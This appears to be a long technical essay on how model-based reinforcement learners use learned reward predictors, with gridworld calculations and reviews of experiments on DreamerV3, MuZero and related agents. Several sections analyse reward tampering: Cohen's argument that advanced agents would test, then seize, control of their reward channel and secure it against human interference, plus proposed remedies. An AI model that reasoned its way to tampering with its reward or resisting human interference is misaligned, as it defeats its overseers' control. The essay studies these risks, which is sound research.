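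Let $A$ be "the agent goes left", with $C(A)=0.5$ and $C(\mathring{A})=0.4$. Since the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.2, and the probability that at least one is true is 0.7. Suppose the agent then learns that at least one is true. Its belief in $\mathring{A}$ rises to $0.4/0.7$, about 0.57, but its belief in $\mathring{A}$ given $A$ is still $0.2/0.5=0.4$. The two are no longer independent, so the equation fails.

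Some philosophers reject the argument. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) contends that Invariance conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis assumed. However, it also offers a way to refute, without Invariance, every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness. *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* (Campbell 2017) argues that one of Lewis's essential assumptions can be proved false from principles he accepted.

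A planner that maximises a predicted number doesn't depend on how that dispute ends. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires things to the extent of their *expected* goodness, and argued that both Humeans and their opponents can accept this because it is consistent with decision theory. With reward in place of goodness, that is what a planner computes. For one step it is

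$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;\hat r(s')$$

where the dynamics model supplies the probability of each next state $s'$ and the reward predictor supplies $\hat r$. If a step left reaches the coin with probability 0.4, it scores 0.4. That number is a belief conditional on the action, like the 0.4 in Lewis's example that did not move. Lewis's argument is therefore no obstacle to a learned forecast being part of a planner's decision objective.

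### A switch in the corridor

In the corridor so far, the reward predictor could be wrong about whether the coin or the wall earned the reward. Even if it is right, a question can remain. Suppose a wire runs from the coin sensor to the agent's training process. When the agent steps onto the coin, the sensor puts a 1 on the wire, the training process receives it and the episode ends. A lamp visible to the agent lights up whenever the wire carries a 1.

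The coin stays in cell 9, and the designers install a switch in cell 1 that also puts a 1 on the wire. The reward function is unchanged and gives 0 for the switch, but the observed reward there would be 1. The agent has watched the designers try the switch while its training process was unplugged. Its dynamics model therefore correctly predicts that stepping onto cell 1 lights the lamp and ends the episode, but the agent has no record of any reward there.

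Two predictors fit all of the agent's records perfectly. The event predictor outputs 1 when the agent collects the coin, and the signal predictor outputs 1 when the lamp lights. From cell 4, a planner using the event predictor scores walking left at 0 and walking right at 0.656, so it goes right and collects the coin. With the signal predictor, left scores 0.81 and right still scores 0.656, so it goes left to the switch. Turner's trash-collecting robot faced a similar choice about its reward button, but its choice depended on which habits training had strengthened.

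Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes the same problem with a robot that should put an apricot on a plate. Its designers intended a real apricot to be the only effective way to get the reward, but a capable enough agent could gain control of the reward channel. Michael Cohen's version, from Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, has a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the box, and software turns the picture into the agent's reward. The agent can take its reward to be the number on the box (the "distal" model) or the number the camera sees (the "proximal" model). The two numbers differ only if something comes between the box and the camera, such as a sheet of paper with another number on it.

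Training favours the signal predictor because the regression target is the reward signal the agent receives. If the agent ever presses the switch, the event predictor is off by a full point and the signal predictor is exactly right. No experiment the agent can run would favour the event predictor.

### Would a capable planner run the test?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that when we send a sufficiently advanced agent a large reward to show that we are satisfied, it may conclude that the sending itself was what satisfied us, and “no observation can refute that”. An agent that concluded this would try to control how its reward reaches it.

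The corridor shows what the test is worth. Suppose the planner gives the signal predictor a probability $p$ of being right and has $N$ episodes left. If it tries the switch and the signal predictor is right, it can earn 0.81 in every episode instead of 0.656. If the event predictor is right, it wastes one episode. Trying the switch pays when

$$0.154\,p\,N>0.656\,(1-p)$$

At $p=0.1$, the test is worth running if at least 39 episodes remain. The threshold is about 420 episodes at $p=0.01$ and five at even odds. In the interview, Cohen describes an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. It shouldn't bother to test, and the formula gives the same result, since the test would be worth running only if more than four billion episodes remained.

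The full argument has six assumptions. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for a prize competition, Cohen estimated how likely each assumption was to fail. Cohen deliberately chose percentages that favor the optimist. They apply to agents from developers who are not trying to avoid the problem.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it might fail | Cohen's estimate |
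|---|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a person | The task is narrow enough for fixed habits | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and weighs the cost and benefit of learning | The agent is pessimistic by design, or stays close to imitating people | 40% that it fails for at least 40% |
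| It has no large built-in bias against the signal hypothesis | The agent has only ever seen chessboards | 25% that it fails for at least 35% |
| A test that separates the hypotheses is cheap | The agent has a short horizon, or has stopped learning | 30% that it fails for at least 30% |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | The designers seal the agent in a room | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
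| It can beat a less capable opponent wherever winning is possible | The agent is only about as capable as people | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

The first four assumptions lead to the test, and only they matter for what a reward predictor predicts. The third matters most. The other two concern what happens after the test, when the agent tries to secure its reward permanently against human interference. Cohen allowed a 10% chance that every such agent breaks at least one assumption.

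That third assumption can fail for an agent that has only played chess. To such an agent, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the result, so it would dismiss the second without testing it. Cohen expects this to be rare among agents that work in the real world, since they need to model computers and cameras anyway, and adding the reward channel makes that model only slightly more complex. A corridor agent that can't see the lamp is in the same position as the chess agent.

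Designers might try to teach the difference by putting paper in front of the camera a few times and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen replies that the signal hypothesis can be adjusted to fit these lessons. It becomes "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", and it can assign any reward when someone does. Each lesson makes the hypothesis slightly more complicated without refuting it. He still thinks it is worth investigating whether enough lessons would create a bias strong enough to rule out the signal hypothesis.

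The second assumption fails for the agents described so far. MuZero, for example, doesn't hold two hypotheses about reward and calculate the gain from testing them. Suppose a MuZero-like agent in the corridor gives the coin and the lamp equal weight, as ordinary gradient descent would if both weights started at zero. It predicts a reward of 1 at the coin and 0.5 at the switch, so left scores 0.405 and the agent keeps collecting the coin, however many episodes remain. But if it steps on the switch by accident, it observes a reward of 1, and the only weights that fit both observations are 0 for the coin and 1 for the lamp. From then on it goes to the switch. Today's designs would reach Cohen's conclusion through random exploration rather than deliberate testing.

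Cohen compares reinforcement learning with evolution, which can only try out a human trait on real people and had no chance to prepare us for sperm banks. An algorithm with a model of the world can train a policy on situations the agent has never encountered. If a Dreamer-style agent's imagined sequences include the switch and its reward predictor forecasts the signal, the policy could learn to press a switch it has never touched. If the reward predictor forecasts the event instead, the same training teaches the policy to ignore the switch.

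### The objection from fixed goals

Turner and Pope reject the premise that an advanced agent will try to get reward. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to treat the score as evidence of what counts as success in that game, work out what produces it, and pursue that. He considers this the same as deliberately optimising reward. His opponents reply that people manage new games by starting with prior ideas of what success is and updating them.

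Cohen also thinks humans are a poor counterexample, because many of our desires came directly from evolution rather than from learning from reward. He thought Turner and Pope assumed that the brain is purely a reinforcement learner. A commenter pointed out that their account also includes learning by prediction and genetically specified reward circuits, so Cohen seems to have misread them on this point.

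The same commenter made a better objection with the example of a monk who understands that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but declines them because they would redirect him towards goals he doesn't have now. The monk has worked out where reward comes from, as Cohen's first assumption requires, without making reward his goal. Cohen replied that an agent deliberately optimises reward if it refines its idea of success by observing reward and then pursues success, whatever its ultimate reasons. The commenter answered that a gamer who refines his idea of success in that way still doesn't want a high score from cheating.

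The monk needs something that keeps his goal fixed while his predictions change. A planner whose only goal is the output of its reward predictor lacks this. When the observed reward at the switch corrects its forecast, the planner pursues something different in the next episode. Cohen's argument is therefore stronger against agents that plan with a reward predictor than against the model-free policies Turner mainly had in mind. It is weaker against planners that store their goal somewhere other than in the forecast.

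### Benign world models

Cohen had run into the ambiguity earlier, while trying to design an agent that wouldn't seek power. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) put the agent and a human operator in a sealed room. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent acts only to raise the current episode's reward. Influence over the outside world seems useless to the agent, since it has received all of that episode's rewards by the time the operator leaves.

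This reasoning has a gap, because the agent might be unsure whether the reward that counts is the one the operator gave or the one the computer stored. If the stored reward counts, the agent could try to trick the operator into doing something after leaving the room that leads someone to tamper with the memory cell. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, a world model that predicts the given reward and one that predicts the stored reward fit the agent's experience equally well.

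Cohen and colleagues call a world model benign if the reward it predicts corresponds to some feature of the real world that the agent's actions in an episode can't affect through the outside world. A model that predicts what the operator types is benign, while one that predicts what the memory holds after a later break-in isn't. The definition doesn't mention the task, and the operator may type a high number for a convincing but wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues accept that their agent has a reason to be convincing. In the corridor example, a benign model can still be a signal predictor if the agent can't reach the switch through the outside world.

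Data can't choose between the models, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by how much better one model predicted the observations, and here that factor is 1. The prior odds therefore last until something tampers with the memory. Cohen and colleagues set the prior to favour models that need little memory while an episode is running:

$$w(\nu)\propto\beta^{\ell}$$

Here $\nu$ is a world model, $\ell$ is the number of memory cells it may use during an episode, and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks both the room and the outside world should need more memory. If it needs ten more cells and $\beta$ is one half, its prior weight is 1,024 times smaller, other things being equal. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on benign models approaches 1.

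The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate one. It also requires an agent that can consider an enormous class of world models, so nobody could run it. AIXI, the theoretical agent that Turner used as his example of direct search on reward, has no preference for models that use less memory. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, note that one of AIXI's hypotheses is that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so it would probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs.

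### Judging the future by the current reward function

Another approach leaves the forecast alone and changes how the planner uses it. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose what they call current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. At step $k$, an ordinary reward maximiser counts the reward that it will actually receive at each later step $t$, under whatever rule is in force by then. Their agent scores every future state by the rule in force now:

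$$\text{ordinary: }\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma^{\,t-k}R_t(s_t)\qquad\qquad\text{current-RF: }\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma^{\,t-k}R_k(s_t)$$

Suppose the switch in cell 1 is replaced with a control panel that rewrites the reward function to give 1 at every step from then on, and the episode continues after the rewrite. The ordinary maximiser scores the panel at $0.81\times10=8.1$ and goes there. The current-RF agent scores the steps after the rewrite with the reward function from before it, which rewards only the coin. If the agent visits the panel, its best plan is to walk back for the coin afterwards, which takes eleven steps in all and scores 0.349. Going straight to the coin scores 0.656, so it does that instead.

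This protects the rule, but not the information that the rule takes in. The original switch is worth nothing to an agent whose current rule looks at the coin, but an agent whose current rule looks at the lamp will still go to the switch. Everitt and co-workers treat tampering with the reward function's input as a separate problem and propose separate remedies. In his essay, Cohen objects that their solution works only in an environment the agent already knows, so someone would have to write an accurate model of the world by hand. He also thinks that tampering with the rule is a "phantom" problem for model-based agents, because if they know the reward function, they don't need to model it as something their actions could change.

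MuZero's search works much like a current-RF agent, since it scores every simulated step with its current reward predictor. When the reward function is learned, the current-RF proposal preserves whatever the predictor has learned to predict. An event predictor keeps tracking the coin, and a signal predictor keeps tracking the lamp. The proposal doesn't determine which of the two the agent has, and if training continues, a single accidental press can still turn one into the other.

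### Reward as evidence about values

In an online discussion with Byrnes, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth separated the reward forecast from the agent's goal within the predictor. In his account, the agent keeps updating a model of its reward function to match the rewards it observes. Its values are a hidden variable in that model, which it has to infer from its rewards. The model can also include the possibility that heroin "hacks" the reward function and produces reward unrelated to the agent's values. The agent plans with its estimate of those values, so it may never take the heroin even though it correctly predicts the reward.

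A calculation for the switch shows how this differs from regression. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that standing on cell 1 is truly valuable, in which case the reward would be 1. If it isn't valuable, the reward is 1 only if the switch interferes with the wire, and the agent puts the probability of that at $q$. It steps on the switch and receives 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that cell 1 is valuable is now

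$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\,q}$$

With $q=0.9$, this is about 0.11, barely higher than before. The agent now forecasts a reward of 1 at the switch, since both explanations imply it, but values the cell at only 0.11. Planning with values, it scores left at 0.089 and right at 0.656 and returns to the coin. Further presses don't change this value, because both explanations predict the same reward every time. A regression-trained predictor would have rated the switch as highly as the coin after the same press.

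The agent has to suspect interference beforehand, but not strongly, since it still prefers the coin if $q$ is above about 0.026. If $q$ is 0, one press persuades it completely. In Cohen's terms, this model's structure is a bias against the hypothesis that the signal is what matters, so his third assumption fails by design. He would presumably ask why an advanced agent should keep such a bias, and whether anyone could build it in.

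Byrnes raised the second of those problems. Some variable in the agent's world model has to be labeled to connect it to decisions, and he asked how the right variable would get the label, or what would happen if the world model had no suitable variable. He thinks the true value function sits outside the world model, as it does in AlphaZero. An adult may also have a representation of their own values, but that representation is distinct from the values themselves, just as a mental picture of an arm is distinct from the arm.

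Wentworth conceded part of this. He agreed that estimated values can't directly control each decision, because people sometimes knowingly act against their values. He still had many open questions about the label, and guessed that the part of the human world model that deals with values has a good deal of built-in structure, though he did not yet know the details.

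## Testing whether behaviour follows the reward predictor

The designers of an artificial agent can change one learned component, leave the rest alone and see what the agent does. Byrnes and Wentworth can't swap parts of a brain to settle where a person's values are located.

Tests are needed because the code shows where the predicted reward goes, but not how much each input affects the agent's behaviour. MuZero's search combines predicted reward with a learned value and a learned policy, and in practice any one of them could decide nearly every move. The table lists four tests and the result to expect for each role a reward predictor can have.

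| What to change | What to hold fixed | If the agent chooses by predicted reward | If predicted reward only trained the policy | If nothing uses the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward predictor (swap in another) | All other parts, with learning off | Behaviour changes at once | It changes only after more imagined training | It never changes |
| The accuracy of the forecasts | The task and the rest of the agent | The agent fails where the forecasts fail and recovers as soon as they improve | It fails there too, but needs more training to recover | Failures have nothing to do with forecast errors |
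| The amount of search | All learned weights | Choices move towards higher predicted reward | There is no search to change | Predicted reward explains none of the change |
| Nothing (compare forecasts with outcomes) | The predictor | Forecasts are too high for the options it chose | They are too high for the options the policy came to favour | Errors are unrelated to choices |

### Swapping the reward

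The swap resembles an experiment psychologists run on rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by following it with a drug that makes the rat sick, and later let the rat press the lever again without delivering food. If the rat presses less, it must be combining two things it learned separately: that the lever brings food and that the food is now bad. If it keeps pressing, its habit no longer depends on the food's current value. Rats tend to press less after brief training but often keep pressing after heavy training. The experimenters withhold food during the test because otherwise the rat could learn from the new result of each press. For the same reason, an agent's designers should switch off learning after the swap.

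Suppose an experimenter replaces the corridor agent's reward predictor with one that outputs 1 for a step onto cell 0 and 0 for everything else, and changes its search so that an episode ends at either end of the corridor. The coin stays in cell 9. From cell 4, a planner that searches five steps now scores walking left at 0.729 and walking right at 0, so the agent turns round immediately.

A planner that searches three steps has the same new predictor but also relies on the old learned values. It scores left at 0.349 and right at 0.656, so it moves right. From cell 6, its search reaches the wall, where the predicted reward is 0, and the agent turns back to cell 5. The wall is out of range from there, so the agent turns right again, and it moves between the two cells indefinitely. Its first two moves alone would wrongly suggest that the reward predictor doesn't matter.

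A Dreamer-style policy would also keep walking right after the swap, since it acts without consulting the predictor. More imagined training should change that, but may not if the designers continue training the old policy. If that policy goes right with probability 0.964 in every cell, fewer than two in a million of its imagined sequences would walk straight from cell 4 to cell 0, compared with one in sixteen for a fresh policy that moves at random. So if the agent changes course immediately after the swap, that is strong evidence that it chooses by predicted reward, but if it doesn't, that is only weak evidence against it.

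Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, ran this test on agents that they had designed for it. Their world model follows DreamerV3's, except that they split the reward predictor in two. A small network estimates a few properties $s$ of the situation, such as the agent's coordinates, from the model's internal state $z_t,h_t$. A rule written by the designers then converts those properties into a reward:

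$$p(r_t\mid z_t,h_t)=\sum_{s}p(r_t\mid s)\;p_\phi(s\mid z_t,h_t)$$

If the network gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent is in the goal's column and 0.8 that it is in the goal's row, the predicted chance of reward is 0.72. To set a new task, the designers replace $p(r_t\mid s)$ and the corresponding rule for when an episode ends, which requires no new data.

The agents trained with a single goal in the top-right room of a four-room layout, or with a single set of targets in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Tamassia and colleagues then moved the goal to the opposite room, or the targets to the opposite side, and used a tree search with 256 expansions to choose each move. The search used no learned value, so it avoided the problem that affects the three-step corridor planner.

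The agent solved the new tasks in 75.6% of trials when the network had learned from labels for the properties in every state, and in 69.6% with labels for only a few places. The same search with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model solved 79.3%, which suggests that most of the failures came from too little search rather than from the swap. The results varied a good deal by task. In one version of a three-dimensional task, where each step and turn was half as large as in the other version, the agents failed all nine of the hardest trials under both kinds of labelling.

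This is good evidence that a planner immediately follows whatever replaces its reward predictor. It is less informative about ordinary reward predictors, because the designers wrote the rule that changed and so knew what it tracked. The network beneath that rule can still be wrong. Tamassia and colleagues warn that a network with few labels may map unlabelled places to labelled ones. The agent would then pursue a reward that isn't there and appear to ignore its new reward function, even though it was maximising that function using the wrong coordinates.

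They also froze the dynamics and trained a fresh policy in imagination under the new rule. The fully labelled agents adapted almost immediately to all five tasks. For comparison, they put the new rewards into DreamerV3's old recordings, retrained its reward predictor on them and trained a fresh policy. DreamerV3 failed to adapt to any of the five tasks. When they unfroze the whole world model as well, it succeeded on one, the task with the smallest grid.

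DreamerV3's policy does depend on predicted reward, because it is trained on it. On two of the tasks, however, DreamerV3 hadn't reliably learned even the original goal. Its internal state, which was learned partly from the old reward, may also have lacked information the new predictor needed. In the corridor, for example, a model that represents cells 0 to 3 as the same place can't be used to predict reward only in cell 0.

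A shared representation can also make behaviour appear to follow the reward predictor when it doesn't. MuZero computes the next hidden state and the predicted reward in one network, so if the designers retrain the reward output without freezing the shared layers, they also alter the dynamics, and the agent's behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to the reward it predicts. The designers can check for this by retraining on the old rewards for the same number of steps and confirming that the behaviour stays the same.

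Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, studied which parts of an agent are worth keeping when the reward changes. They first trained a variant of MuZero with no task, only a curiosity reward that is large in unfamiliar situations. This reward is the error of a network trained to predict the output of a second, random network. They note that the planner maximised the *predicted* curiosity reward, whereas a model-free agent would maximise the measured one. After 150 million steps in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, they gave the agent the game's own rewards for one million steps, keeping some pretrained components and resetting others.

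An agent that kept all its learned components reached a Crafter score of 16.4, compared with 4.4 for one that started from scratch and 50.5 for human experts. The score is a geometric mean of success rates over 22 achievements, which favours unlocking hard ones. Resetting the dynamics model lowered performance, and resetting the policy lowered it further. Keeping the reward and value outputs for the agent's current state made no visible difference.

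This fits the idea that a reward predictor holds the replaceable part of what an agent pursues, while the dynamics model and policy hold skills useful for many goals. However, it isn't a strict swap test, because the agent kept learning from the new rewards throughout. Walker and colleagues chose this design because, without further learning, resetting any component would have ruined performance regardless of its role. The agent also has separate outputs for imagined steps, which matter more to its search, and keeping those helped slightly. Pretraining helped much less when the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, the advantage over training from scratch was small and faded after about 20 million of 85 million frames.

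A swap can also fail because the agent doesn't know enough about the world to reach the new goal. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained dynamics models on the task of balancing a pole on a cart near the centre of a track. They then planned with the same models under reward functions that put the goal up to 1.0 units away. The planner did well with nearby goals and worse with distant ones, where the models had little training data. It was maximising the new reward in every case, but its simulations were too unreliable to get it to the distant goals.

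### States where the forecast is wrong

The designers can also leave the predictor in place and look for states where it is wrong. If predicted reward guides behaviour, the agent should fail to collect rewards that the predictor misses. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found this pattern in DreamerV3.

The experiments use four tasks. Two of them, RoboDesk and Hand, are robot tasks modified so that the agent must complete several steps in order, with a reward of 300 for each step on top of small continuous rewards. In RoboDesk, a robot arm pushes one block into a bin, pushes another off the table and presses a button. In Hand, a robotic hand turns a block to a sequence of orientations. In the third task, Earthmoving, a wheel loader picks up rocks and dumps them in a truck. The fourth task is Crafter.

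DreamerV3's reward predictor missed many of the large, rare rewards in all four environments. In RoboDesk, it did not reliably predict the reward for completing the second step, and the policy learned the first step and then got stuck. In Earthmoving, it missed the rewards for dumping rocks, and the policy often dropped them outside the truck.

Lee and colleagues propose that missing a rare reward can give a predictor a lower error than predicting it at the wrong moment. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at a single step. A predictor that puts it one step early makes two errors of 1, for a summed squared error of 2. A predictor that outputs 0 throughout makes one error, for a total of 1. If the predictor is unsure of the timing, its best output depends on the loss. When the reward is equally likely at any of three steps, the best output is a third at each step under squared error, but 0 at all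 three under absolute error. This may be why switching to absolute error made DreamerV3 do much worse on RoboDesk.

The remedy was to smooth the rewards over time before the predictor learned from them:

$$\tilde r_t=\sum_{i=-L}^{L}f_i\,r_{t+i},\qquad \sum_{i=-L}^{L}f_i=1$$

The weights $f_i$ add up to 1, so smoothing moves reward between steps without changing the undiscounted total. Uniform smoothing over nine steps turns a reward of 1 into nine rewards of 1/9. A predictor that is one step early then makes two errors of 1/9, for a summed squared error of about 0.025. Leaving the reward out gives about 0.111, so predicting it one step early gives the lower error. Lee and colleagues also tried Gaussian smoothing, which puts most of the weight near the original step, and a moving average that spreads the reward only over later steps.

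With Gaussian and uniform smoothing, the learning curves on RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving rose faster and ended higher than DreamerV3's, over three runs each. Smoothing made little difference on seven standard control tasks and six Atari games, where rewards were already easy to predict.

Intervening was important here because poor reward prediction and poor performance could have had a shared cause. In RoboDesk, the camera does not clearly show when the block first touches the bin. That makes the reward hard to predict, but it also makes the task hard to perform, even for an agent that never uses its reward predictor. Smoothing changed only the reward predictor's targets, not the images or the robot, and performance improved. Making the reward predictor larger had a negligible effect. Choosing sequences with rare rewards for half of the replay helped, but less than smoothing did.

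Lee and colleagues also smoothed the rewards for TD-MPC, an agent that uses its reward predictor to plan and trains its value predictor on recorded rewards. On Hand, the agent completed the tasks with smoothing, whereas without it the agent failed to consistently complete even the first rotation. Both predictors learned from the smoothed rewards, and either could account for the improvement, so this result is not good evidence that the planner follows predicted reward. A cleaner test would train the reward predictor on smoothed rewards and the value predictor on the original ones. In DreamerV3, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the value predictor learns only from predicted reward, so the improvement there must have come through the reward predictor.

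Crafter seems to be a counterexample. With smoothing, DreamerV3 predicted rewards better for 15 of the 19 achievements that either version ever reached, yet it played worse under Gaussian and uniform smoothing. The accuracy measure counted how often the predictor recognised a real reward but ignored false alarms, where it predicted a reward that wasn't there. Lee and colleagues suspected that these false alarms caused the worse play, because both kinds of smoothing require the predictor to anticipate rewards that haven't arrived yet, which it often can't do. To test this, they tried one-sided smoothing. Spreading each reward only over later steps gave the best play, spreading it both ways was worse, and spreading it only over earlier steps was worst. The versions that required anticipation also produced more false alarms.

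If that explanation is right, Crafter supports the view that the policy learned from the reward predictor's forecasts, including the wrong ones, and a designer has to count both missed rewards and false predictions of reward. In the corridor, a predictor that always outputs 1 never misses a coin, but it is useless because it also predicts coins where there are none.

One failure in one state shows very little, because after the coin moves a Dreamer-style policy can fail with a perfect reward predictor, and a planner can succeed with a wrong one. The designers need to test many states or damage the predictor on purpose. The experiment that replaced ForeCritic with a less accurate selector used a version of the second approach, and the change lowered all three agents' scores.

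### Removing and deepening the search

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tests how much MuZero depends on planning. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including two Atari games, Sokoban, robot control and Go on a 9×9 board. MuZero uses search in training both to set the policy's targets and to select moves, and they turned each use on and off separately. Only the full version still used search after training. They scored each version on a scale from 0% for a random policy to 100% for the full agent.

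| Deep search sets the policy's targets | Search picks moves in training | Search picks moves at test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no (one step of lookahead) | no | no | 46.7% |
| yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| no (one step of lookahead) | yes | no | 66.7% |
| yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| yes | yes | yes | 100% |

The most relevant agent here is the one in the fourth row, which trained with full search but then acted directly from its policy. It still achieved 90.3% of the full agent's score, so in most of these environments little of the trained agent's *performance* depended on computing predicted reward when choosing actions. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. Search had helped mainly by shaping the policy during training.

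Predicted reward may still have been part of the decision objective in the other games. MuZero trains its policy to imitate its search, so the two should agree on familiar positions, and removing one should make little difference. In the corridor, a five-step planner with $w=1$ and a policy that always goes right behave differently only when the coin moves. A score from familiar situations therefore can't show whether the agent would follow its search or its policy when they disagree. To find out, the designers would have to remove search in situations where the two favour different moves.

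Deepening the search gave equally modest results. During training, looking two steps ahead was enough to recover reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go. After training, raising the number of simulations to 625 per move lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points compared with the standard budget, possibly because small errors in the learned model built up. When Hamrick and colleagues ran the search on the real game instead of the learned model, the median score rose by only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled, but some of that gain came from information the player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

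MuZero's search normally explores the moves that its policy favours. The most dramatic result came when Hamrick and colleagues replaced this with a breadth-first search, which tries every move regardless. Performance collapsed, even when the search ran on the real game, where the value predictor was the only learned component still in use. They attribute the collapse to value estimates that are badly wrong for moves the policy seldom makes. Without the test on the real game, an experimenter might well have blamed the reward predictor.

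*What model does MuZero learn?* describes experiments that isolate predicted reward better. The researchers trained MuZero agents on a pole-balancing task, a lunar lander and the Atari game Breakout. For each sequence of up to eight actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the environment would give. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

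They then removed the value predictor from the search and scored each path by simulating random moves to a fixed horizon, so the score was predicted reward alone. Without the policy to guide it, this search failed completely in the lunar lander and Breakout and did poorly at pole balancing. With the policy restored, it beat the policy acting alone in the lunar lander and pole balancing, but not in Breakout. Measurements in pole balancing indicated that the policy helps by keeping the simulated paths close to familiar behaviour, where the predicted rewards were more accurate.

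MuZero's rule for choosing which action $a$ to simulate next shows how strong this effect can be. It picks the action with the highest

$$Q(a)+c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average score of earlier simulations through $a$, $N(a)$ is their number, $\pi(a)$ is the policy's probability for $a$, and $c$ is about 1.25. Suppose the policy has learned to go right with probability 0.964, as in the earlier example, and the coin is still in cell 9. The designers swap in a predictor that also gives a reward of 1 for cell 0, which makes going left slightly better, at 0.729 against 0.656.

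If an untried action counts as 0 and every simulation to the right returns 0.656, the search will not try going left until it has run about 260 simulations. The Atari version of MuZero runs 50. With that budget, the agent keeps going right, even though its reward predictor, if evaluated at cell 0, would predict enough reward to make turning round the better choice. The agent's decision objective includes predicted reward, but only for the options that the policy leads the search to try.

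In the swap test, too, an agent whose search is guided by a strong policy may not respond to a new reward predictor, and the designers could wrongly conclude that predicted reward plays no part in its behaviour. They can check for this by setting the policy's probabilities to equal values and repeating the swap. If the search uses a learned model, though, it will then reach states where the model's predictions are poor. Where a simulator is available, running the search on the true dynamics avoids both problems.

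### Forecasts that are too high for the chosen option

The remaining test uses only the errors in the forecasts. Forecasts that are right on average are too high about as often as too low, but the ones an agent chooses because they are highest tend to be too high. Suppose the corridor agent stands before ten identical corridors, each with a coin worth 1 at the same distance, and its forecasts for the coins are off by random amounts. It enters the corridor with the highest forecast, which is probably too high.

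To calculate the size of the effect, let there be $n$ options with the same true value and give the forecast for option $i$ an error $\epsilon_i$, where the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent takes the option with the highest forecast, so its error is the largest of the $n$. The probability that all $n$ errors are below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and its average is

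$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \epsilon_i\big]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\;n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

with $\varphi$ the normal density. For two options this is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56. For ten it is about 1.54 and for a hundred about 2.51. If the corridor agent's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.1, it expects a reward of about 1.154 from the corridor it enters and receives 1. Someone who picked corridors at random and checked the same predictor would find no bias.

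If each forecast is right on average, an agent that picks the option with the highest forecast will on average get no more than that forecast. The highest forecast is at least as high as the forecast for the best option, which on average equals the best option's true value. No option is worth more than that. This holds even if the options have different true values or the forecast errors are not normal or independent.

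The bias is smaller when the options are further apart. When two options' true values differ by two standard deviations, it falls from 0.56 to about 0.21, because the agent usually chooses the better option even without overestimating it. If an agent faces easy choices, its forecasts may look unbiased even though it is maximising them.

Evidence that agents exploit errors in this way comes mostly from dynamics models. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, in *Mismatched No More*, warn that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. In one experiment, they gave an agent in a grid world a coarse model that had to make the same predictions for every cell in a 3×3 block. Near an obstacle, the model averaged blocked and open cells and predicted that the agent had some chance of walking through. An agent that maximised reward in this model tried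 to go through the obstacle and never reached the goal.

Their remedy is to subtract reward where the model looks unrealistic. A classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones, and the agent maximises roughly

$$\tilde r=\log r+\log\frac{C}{1-C}$$

where $C$ is the classifier's probability that the transition is real. When $C$ is 0.5, the classifier can't tell the difference and the reward is unaffected. When $C$ is 0.1, the agent loses about 2.2. With this penalty, the agent found its way round the obstacle using the same coarse model.

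On a robot task of opening a drawer, Eysenbach and colleagues compared their approach with MBPO, a widely used method that trains a policy on simulated experience. MBPO's estimates of future reward became very large, and they say these estimates "suggest model exploitation". That suspicion is reasonable, but value learning can inflate estimates even without a model, because each estimate is trained partly on the next one and the policy favours actions whose estimates are too high. MBPO also doesn't plan when it acts, so inflated estimates would show that something in the agent selects for high predicted reward, but not whether this happens during training or when the agent chooses an action.

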